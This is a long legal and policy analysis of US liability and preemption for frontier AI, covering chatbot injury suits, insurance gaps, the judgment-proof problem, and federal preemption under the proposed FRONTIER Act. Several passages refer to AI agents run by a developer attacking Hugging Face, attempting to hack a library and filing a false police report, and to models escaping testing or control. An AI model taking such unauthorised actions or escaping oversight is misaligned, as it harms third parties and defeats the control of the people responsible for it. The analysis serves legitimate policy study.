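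The proceeding began with 12 cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the eight in the original request. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four of the eight, the plaintiffs also invoke the California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Breaking a safety statute can count as a breach of duty, so the plaintiffs might not have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done. They would still need to show that the statute covers a company whose chatbot produced the words. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on 14 October, which the group expects to join the proceeding.

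One of the coordinated cases concerns a victim who was not the chatbot's user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. Her estate sued in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural, but the Adams case could show whether a developer owes a duty to people who never agreed to use its product, a group that would include most victims of an AI-enabled attack.

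### Products, speech and Section 230

Product liability law generally does not cover services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the *Garcia* judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq describes the question as still open, which is compatible with the ruling because the judge was deciding only whether the case could go forward. In the California proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company told the Florida court hearing the university shooting cases that ChatGPT cannot be a product.

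A ruling that chatbots are not products would not necessarily end the cases. In the California litigation over social media and young users, Kuhl (2023), in *Social Media Cases*, held that the platforms were not products but allowed a negligence claim to continue. Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, reports that the court sent three of those cases to trial in November 2025. If judges treat chatbots the same way, plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness but could still recover damages.

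OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. The protection applies in private lawsuits too, because a court that awards damages is using the state's power. FIRE's main precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after a guidebook wrongly identified some mushrooms as safe. A federal appeal court rejected their claims against the publisher, reasoning that the book's paper and binding might be a product but its ideas were not, and that liability could discourage people from writing about practical subjects. Another appeal court applied similar reasoning to a suit that blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for a suicide.

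FIRE argues that the threat to speech is greater with AI because a developer, unlike a newspaper, cannot check every statement in advance, and so might block whole subjects, including useful medical or legal information. The argument is strong when the alleged defect is a wrong fact in an answer, but weaker when plaintiffs object to features that build emotional dependence or to the lack of a safeguard that ends a dangerous conversation. FIRE accepts that AI's different functions, including agents that take action, may not all raise the same First Amendment issues. A company would have trouble arguing that a break-in by its agents was protected expression.

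The *Garcia* judge let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A widow suing over the Florida State University shooting has argued that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Even if chatbot output counts as speech, some speech can lead to damages. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

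Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, keeps courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else provided. It protects a forum from most suits over its users' posts. The defence fits a chatbot much less well because a chatbot composes its own replies, though a developer might invoke it when a chatbot repeats a passage from another website. National Law Review describes the defence as highly unlikely to succeed but lists it among the questions courts have not settled. The social media rulings also help plaintiffs, because the California court refused to extend Section 230 to claims about the platforms' own conduct.

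### The nonprofits' suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from building more capable AI. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The nonprofits seek no damages. The order they want would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

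The suit rests on the UCL, as does the one California's attorney general filed four days later. The nonprofits argue that frontier development is an unfair practice because it violates three public policies in California law: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorized access. Their examples include the attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to hack a University of New Mexico library, and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

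They also cite the companies' own statements. Dario Amodei, for instance, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But a forecast about AI as a whole is weak evidence that one company's next model will cause a particular harm, and Amodei's phrase covers many outcomes short of human extinction.

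The nonprofits must first show standing, the right to bring the case. Under the UCL, private plaintiffs have standing only if they lost money or property. The four groups say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time countering one of Aetna's policies. An organisation must have spent the money on something other than the lawsuit, and the practice it challenges must have interfered with its existing work. The groups therefore have a plausible route to standing, but they need records showing what each company's conduct cost them.

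The requested order poses a harder problem. A judge would need a way to decide whether one model is "more capable" than another. A new model might write better code but know less biology, or match an older model's ability at a tenth of the cost. Enforcing the order would require access to unreleased models and experts to test them, possibly for years. California courts can decline relief under the UCL if granting it would force them to take over a regulatory agency's work. The nonprofits can answer that no California agency has the power to halt frontier development, so the court would not be displacing a regulator. The companies can point to SB 53, in which the legislature chose to require disclosure instead.

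OpenAI made a broader version of this objection in an earlier federal case. A Hawaii resident asked for an order keeping OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's article in Today Headline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

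Courts are more comfortable with precise orders than with vague ones. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and give his chat logs to the woman who had sued. That order concerned one account and an identifiable person in danger. Florida has asked for outside oversight of OpenAI's development, a request that Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) described as still pending in November. That request falls somewhere between precise and vague, since a judge could at least check whether an overseer was in place.

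A complete freeze therefore looks unlikely. It would also leave developers outside the lawsuit free to continue, including those in other countries, and the five companies would surely raise this when the judge weighed the harm to each side. If the case survives the first motions, it is more likely to produce documents about other incidents or an order limited to unsafe testing.

### Why damages are a weak deterrent to catastrophe

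A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the damage:

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

But the developer can lose at most its own $100 billion, so its expected loss is:

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

A safeguard that cost $3 billion and removed the risk would give society a net gain of $7 billion. But the developer would be spending $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would refuse if it considered only money. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court judgment has little effect beyond what the defendant can pay.

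The problem appears only when the harm exceeds the company's assets, as the table shows for the same company and the same 1% risk.

| Possible harm | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss | Share the developer bears |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% |

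Ordinary liability could therefore work reasonably well for an incident that just meets SB 53's $1 billion threshold, provided that victims can prove their claims. If they had only a 50% chance of proving them, each figure for the developer's expected loss would fall by half. An extreme catastrophe might leave no court able to award damages.

Even a very valuable developer might be unable to fully compensate the victims of a disaster. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says Anthropic is expected to be worth more than $1 trillion when it sells shares to the public, but that value depends on future sales, which would probably collapse after a disaster. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion, about 13% of a $1 trillion loss, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppliers owed money under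 those contracts could compete with victims for whatever remained.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could help cover damages that exceed a developer's assets. An insurer covering the full $1 trillion would need to charge at least $10 billion if there were a 1% chance of having to pay, and the developer could lower that premium by proving that it had become safer. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's precautions.

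No such policy exists for frontier AI. The fullest account of the market is CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself, and that Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement in 2025. Both companies have also reportedly looked at captives, which are subsidiaries that a company sets up to insure its own risks. A captive gives the group no additional money to pay victims unless it passes risk to outside insurers.

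Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share sale that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The nonprofits cite this warning in their complaint. The warning is better evidence that Anthropic does not expect insurance to pay for a catastrophe than that it thinks one is likely, because companies list remote dangers in registration statements partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

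Insurers are cautious for two main reasons. They normally rely on losses being roughly independent, so that premiums from many customers pay for accidents at a few, but a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers also cannot see how a company uses or controls its AI, which makes it hard to tell a careful customer from a reckless one, and they have little claims history to use instead. CSIS compares an error by Air Canada's chatbot, which cost 812 Canadian dollars, with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

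Many older business policies do not mention AI and so probably cover some of the harm it causes, but insurers are now seeking to exclude it. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies has been available since 1 January 2026. An exclusion proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley would bar cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover because of a plaintiff's allegation alone. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own.

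An October 2025 report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 13 as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. Many of the exclusions simply reflect what each type of policy is for, so the count makes the market look emptier than it is. Businesses can still generally insure against:

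- bodily injury and damage to physical property from defective AI, under product or general liability policies;
- privacy and security breaches, under cyber policies;
- discrimination by AI hiring tools, under employment policies.

A few specialist insurers sell insurance designed for AI, and some ask about a customer's safety practices before selling it, but their coverage limits are only $25 million to $50 million.

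CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in practice, because many businesses won't do what they can't insure. That is plausible for a hospital or a small manufacturer, but it applies poorly to frontier developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have kept building new models with little insurance. Developers also pass some of their risk to their business customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months. Someone outside the contract who is injured by the AI has not agreed to that cap and can still sue for more.

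### Strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Strict liability would extend the rule for defective products to a frontier AI developer's activities, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts already apply such a rule to activities that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives. It would suit frontier AI in one respect, because outsiders rarely know what precautions a developer could have taken. If victims had only an even chance of proving negligence, the developer in the earlier example would expect to lose $500 million. Strict liability could raise that to $1 billion, but not to $10 billion, because the company's assets would still cap the payment.

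Opponents of strict liability object that a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause while collecting only part of their benefit. It might then withhold a model that does more good than harm, or refuse to answer questions on whole subjects, as FIRE fears. Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting strict liability to harm in which no user made the decisive choice, such as when a model escapes from testing. This rule would not cover deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist getting a model's help with a weapon.

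Punitive damages offer a way to charge a company before a catastrophe bankrupts it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award them after smaller accidents in which the developer took a risk too large to insure. In the example, $9 billion of the expected harm never reaches the developer. Suppose the same carelessness has a 30% chance of first causing a minor accident that leads to a lawsuit. The punitive award that would close the gap is:

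$9 billion ÷ 30% = $30 billion

The developer could pay that and would have a strong reason to prevent both the minor accident and the catastrophe. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the uncovered harm would be $900 million and the right award would be only $3 billion.

Existing law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness does not qualify. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution. If the minor accident cost its victims $50 million, a $30 billion award would be 600 times that amount. Courts may consider how much harm the conduct could have caused, but the proposal would extend that principle much further. A state legislature could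 relax its own rules on punitive damages but not the constitutional limit.

Compulsory insurance would require a developer to show, before it did something dangerous, that it could pay for the harm. Massachusetts began requiring drivers to have insurance in 1927, and other states followed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for mandatory liability insurance for AI companies, as there is for nuclear power. He expects insurers to examine developers closely and make them bear more of the cost of their risks.

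The main difficulty with requiring insurance is setting the amount. No developer could meet a state requirement of $1 trillion in cover, so it would work as a ban, while OpenAI would already meet a requirement of $300 million. A requirement of a few billion dollars might attract more insurers and give them a reason to inspect developers' safeguards, though insurers would still care mainly about losses up to that limit. The law would also have to stop companies from meeting the requirement with a captive (an insurer they own) that held too little money.

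Nuclear reactor operators buy private insurance and must pay into a shared pool after a major accident, while federal law caps their total liability. CSIS notes that this system covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under a single federal regulator, whereas an AI model can be in use in thousands of places at once. If about five large AI developers shared a pool, each would have a reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their accidents, but their combined cash might not cover a $1 trillion loss. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses that private insurers cannot absorb. This would help victims, but it could weaken developers' incentive to prevent accidents unless they paid for the protection. States could require developers to carry the first layer of insurance, but a $1 trillion loss is more than any state spends in a year.

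## Whether Washington can override state rules

Congress could pass a statute displacing California's SB 53, the Illinois audits and much of the state liability law that applies to AI developers, but as of December 2026 it has not. President Trump's administration has instead tried to restrain state AI laws with an executive order, a threat to withhold broadband money, a proposed agency statement, a lawsuit and a letter to a state legislator. None of these has removed a state's frontier AI law, but after the administration got involved, a bill died in Utah and Colorado rewrote a law on AI discrimination.

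### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that clashes with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts recognize express, conflict and field preemption.

Express preemption is when Congress bars states, in the text of a statute, from regulating a subject. Court disputes are then mostly about what the words cover. For example, a federal law on medical devices bars state "requirements" that differ from the federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that "requirements" include the duties of care that injury lawsuits enforce, so patients cannot bring most such suits over devices that federal officials have individually approved.

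Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law, even without an explicit clause saying so, when a company cannot obey both or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a suit against Honda for selling a car without an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety systems. The federal statute preserved ordinary injury claims, but the Court held that this did not save a claim that conflicted with the regulators' plan.

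Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that states may not regulate it at all, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. The Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law on this ground in 2012 that penalized immigrants for failing to carry federal registration papers.

Conflict and field preemption both depend on existing federal law. No federal statute imposes safety duties on frontier developers, so there is very little federal law for SB 53 to conflict with, and Congress can't have occupied the field when it has barely legislated on the subject. The White House accord of September doesn't change this because it is voluntary.

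An executive order is mainly an instruction to federal officials. It can bind other people only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. A federal agency can override state law with a regulation, but only within the authority Congress gave it. Presidents have more power to override state law in foreign affairs. In 2003 the Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because the law interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. None of the administration's moves against state AI laws is based on such an agreement.

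Supporters and opponents of preemption largely accept this limit. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told a panel in May that the authority "ultimately lies" with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested each federal attempt at preemption, has written that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

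### The ten-year moratorium

The broadest attempt to override state rules was made in Congress in May 2025, when Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI into a budget bill. In *Buried in Congress's Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight* (2025), Branch and Beller listed laws that the ban could have blocked, including Tennessee's law against AI voice cloning, limits on AI-generated pornography in two-thirds of the states, and a North Dakota rule that only a doctor may deny insurance authorization for treatment.

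The House passed the ten-year ban on nearly all state AI rules, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip its version from the bill. The proposal's breadth helps explain the margin, since it threatened popular laws in Republican states as well as Democratic ones. The vote is therefore weaker evidence of how the Senate would treat a narrower measure. A senator could reject such a broad ban and still want a single national standard for the few companies that train frontier models.

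### Executive Order 14365 and its funding condition

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that it also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws.

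The task force can sue a state, but it can win only by persuading a judge that the state's law conflicts with existing federal law or violates the Constitution. A state that wins can keep its law.

The order's funding condition avoids that problem because it applies even if the state law is valid. States with onerous AI laws become ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal scheme to extend internet access. States can spend these funds on purposes other than building networks. A state would have to give up its AI law to keep the money.

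The president's authority to impose this condition is doubtful. Congress may attach conditions to federal grants if they are clear and related to the grant's purpose. The 2021 statute that created BEAD does not mention state AI laws, so a state could argue that the president has added a condition Congress never approved. The administration can reply that the statute gives the Commerce Department discretion over how states use leftover money. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia separately objected to federal moves against state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's campaign in June as stalled in the courts.

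Even an unlawful funding condition can influence a legislature. A state that needs the money may not want to wait years for a court to rule, and the condition gives a legislator who is unsure about an AI bill one more reason to vote against it.

### The White House framework and the FTC's statement

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to pass the statute that the order could not replace. It proposed overriding state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but leaving states their general powers to protect children and consumers, control zoning and govern their own use of AI. Lennett notes that the framework opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. It would have removed many state-imposed duties without creating a regulator to take over from the states.

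In the framework, the White House also sought something like a shield for developers against state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). Such a shield might help OpenAI in some cases where a ChatGPT user committed a crime. It would be much less relevant to the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was running the agents itself.

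The administration wanted Congress to pass a law based on the framework by the end of 2026. House Republican leaders endorsed it, but Republicans disagreed on the details. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released her own 291-page draft, but the White House declined to adopt her ideas on strict product liability and detailed audits, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework*.

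The Federal Trade Commission tried to base preemption of state AI laws on an existing federal law. On 1 July its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about those laws. Broadband Breakfast describes the proposal as holding that federal regulation implicitly overrides a state statute, such as Colorado's AI Act, wherever the two conflict.

Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, but it is hard to find such a conflict with SB 53. A state law that forced companies to deceive their customers might clash with the FTC's ban on deceptive practices. SB 53 does nearly the opposite by requiring developers to describe their safety practices and forbidding misleading statements about them.

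A policy statement also lacks the legal force of a regulation. Judges can consider the agency's reasoning but don't have to accept it. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to defer to a similar statement in which the Food and Drug Administration claimed that its drug-label rules overrode state injury suits. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC's objection that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". This is slightly too strong, because a valid FTC regulation can probably override a conflicting state rule, but the proposed statement is not a regulation. By the end of November the statement was still a proposal, and no court had ruled against a state AI law as a result of the FTC's theory or the task force's work.

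### Pressure on Utah and Colorado

The administration had more success in state legislatures. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan from companies with widely used chatbots that children could access, and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

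On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Utah Senate majority leader, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

The letter had no legal force, and Utah's senators could have ignored it. They may have had other objections to the bill, so the timing does not prove that the letter stopped it. But Republicans run the Utah legislature, and a public fight with a Republican president over a state bill would have hurt them politically. Broadband Breakfast writes that the White House helped to stop the bill. Voters do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce it next session.

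Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. The act therefore had little to do with catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

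The lawsuits were probably one reason for the change, but not the only one. Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original act, and the legislature had already postponed it once. Since no court ruled, the episode sets no precedent on whether federal law overrode the act. If California had to defend SB 53, it would not face an adverse ruling from Colorado, but its legislators would know that a lawsuit can bring changes without one.

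### From a three-year freeze to section 9(b)

The preemption clause most likely to become law is in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would impose federal duties on frontier developers. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, first proposed a much broader clause in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their authority over what happens once a model is in use.

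DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this language could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office also named California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of a law on marking AI-generated content. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the floor set by state legislation "into a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 state legislatures sent a letter opposing the freeze.

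Some critics supported the draft except for its preemption of state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because the preemption was so sweeping.

The sponsors responded by narrowing the clause, so the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, preempts state rules only on the catastrophic-risk subjects it regulates. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the change met the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft and now backs the bill.

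The text of section 9(b) in the U.S. House of Representatives bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any law, regulation, order or other requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in these areas:

- disclosing to a state or the public how a developer manages or tests for catastrophic risk, and related facts about its models;
- having an outsider audit, evaluate or certify the developer's work on catastrophic risk;
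- reporting safety or security incidents involving an AI model to any government body.

Much depends on the word "new". If it means obligations that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53 would survive. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, states could enforce matching duties but could not demand more. The Office of Rep. Trahan says in its summary that the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which supports a broader reading. The clause also bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the drafters meant to reach existing laws. But the summary is not part of the statute, and companies and states would almost certainly go to court over the meaning of "new".

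Another problem is that the federal duties apply only to frontier developers, while section 9 covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. For disclosure and audits the gap is fairly small, because the bill ties catastrophic risk to frontier models. The incident-reporting clause has no such limit, so a state could not require a smaller developer to report that its model had attacked a hospital's computers, and the bill would not require that report either.

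Section 9 of the July text also has no end date, so it would restrict states until Congress changed it. Fiefia's complaint at the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" fits the June draft better. The July text has no delayed start either, so states could lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have another year to publish their federal safety frameworks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critical analysis, adds that displacing named state laws is risky when the federal replacement might not survive court review.

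### What the savings clauses keep

Four savings clauses protect other state powers. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases and use of AI. Rules on AI use are protected only if they impose no duties on developers over how to develop, train, evaluate or release a model.

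California's consumer protection and nuisance suit against OpenAI would probably fit the first savings clause, since those laws apply to every business. Remedies could be harder to fit, because Section 9(b) covers an "order" as well as a law. Florida, for example, has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier development unless a third party oversees it. OpenAI could argue that such an order imposes an audit on a named AI developer, even though the law behind it is general. Florida could answer that the savings clause preserves a court's application of general law.

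The bill would let states help enforce the federal rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports from developers and seek the bill's penalties, which, unlike SB 53's, can increase daily. An attorney general might therefore have more power over a developer that broke the federal law than California now has under SB 53, but could not fill gaps in the federal duties.

Some stricter measures would fall outside the three listed areas. California's November recommendations included a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Section 9(b) would not expressly forbid such an order, because it is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The bill makes the Commerce Department's emergency power the exclusive means for federal officials to stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, but that provision does not mention states. A developer would have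 to argue that a separate state shutdown power conflicted with the federal scheme. Under the July text, California might be able to order a developer to shut down an escaped model but not to demand a report about it. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that result, and a court might well find a conflict to avoid it.

### The same laws under a ceiling and a floor

Trahan's outline of 19 November would change section 9(b) from a ceiling on state protections to a floor. State laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force, and the act would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast calls this "floor preemption". Since the proposal's full text is not public, the table compares state rules with the federal duties in the July bill.

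| State rule | Ceiling in the July text | Floor in the November outline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Displaces most duties to publish safety information and report incidents, if the clause reaches existing laws | Replaces the 15-day reporting rule with the federal 72-hour one; stricter provisions stay |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Displaces the same duties and the yearly audit | Keeps the audit where it covers more than the federal audit |
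| Ordinary negligence claim | Survives as a general law, unless it conflicts with a federal decision | Survives, probably with the same exception |

The ceiling would have some immediate benefits over SB 53. The federal bill, unlike SB 53, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Under these definitions, the Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to lead to a federal report than a state one. Some of SB 53 would also remain. Its protections for employees who report dangers fall outside the listed areas. Its duty to follow a published framework might also survive, since following a plan is different from disclosing it. But that duty would mean little if California could no longer require a company to publish the plan.

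The main drawback of a federal ceiling would be that only Congress could correct its definition of an incident if that definition later proved too narrow. SB 53's definition proved too narrow within seven months, but California can amend it.

SB 315 would lose more, because audits are its main addition to the California model. The Illinois audit also covers more than the federal bill's yearly audit, which checks only compliance with the framework. If federal law set only a minimum standard, Illinois could probably keep its wider audit. But a company could argue that federal law should override the Illinois audit because the federal system as a whole is more protective, since licensed verifiers would also judge the largest developers' safeguards.

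A workable federal minimum standard must specify how to decide whether a state law is stricter. Federal medical privacy rules offer a model. They preserve "more stringent" state laws and apply that test to each provision separately. A provision can qualify, for example, by giving patients greater access to their records. If courts did the same for AI, federal law would override SB 53's slow reporting deadline but leave its stricter provisions in place. If courts compared whole laws instead, one strong provision might preserve several weak ones or be overridden along with them.

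A negligence claim over the Hugging Face attack would be the least likely of the three to be preempted. A plaintiff who said that OpenAI was careless to let its test continue would be relying on a general duty of care, not on rules about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Conflict preemption could still defeat the claim, as it defeated the suit against Honda. If a federally licensed verifier had judged OpenAI's safeguards acceptable, the company could argue that a state jury should not be allowed to call them careless. The savings clauses might not block that argument, because they limit only the effect of section 9, and the verification system is in section 5.

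Section 5 would also protect the verifiers. After a catastrophe, a victim could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only if wilful misconduct caused it. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, but could not demand documents from the verifier until the verifier had had a chance to seek dismissal. A company that lost billions of dollars in equipment could recover nothing from the verifier, however careless the assessment. The threat of losing its licence would be one of the few consequences a verifier faced for a bad assessment.

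Supporters of a ceiling want to spare developers different rules in each state. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the December panel an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

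Conflicts like that are a good reason for federal rules on the particular subject, but a weaker reason to stop states from regulating frontier developers. Only a few companies qualify as frontier developers, the three existing state laws are very similar, and Illinois already lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. The case for stopping states would be stronger if they set incompatible technical requirements for models. At the same panel, Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Companies would then get most of the uniformity they want, but they would have to meet the strictest state's standards.

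### Burdens on interstate commerce

Courts can strike down state laws even if Congress never passes the FRONTIER Act. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place clearly excessive burdens on that commerce. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule can affect what customers in Texas receive.

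The Supreme Court made that objection less likely to succeed in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. Almost all pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers argued that the law was invalid because it effectively controlled farming in other states. They did not claim that it favoured California's own farmers.

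In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), all nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states. They divided over whether California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs burdened trade too heavily compared with its local benefits. The producers lost, but four justices would have let them continue with that claim, and a majority thought courts should keep weighing burdens against benefits in at least some cases. The decision helps states a great deal, but their laws can still be challenged over the burdens they place on interstate trade.

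SB 53 looks fairly safe under this test. It applies to every frontier developer above its thresholds, wherever the company is based, and several of the most important are based in California. It requires documents and reports, which companies can produce without building a different model for each state. A court would also count preventing mass deaths as a substantial local benefit, although a company could question how much publishing a plan helps to prevent them.

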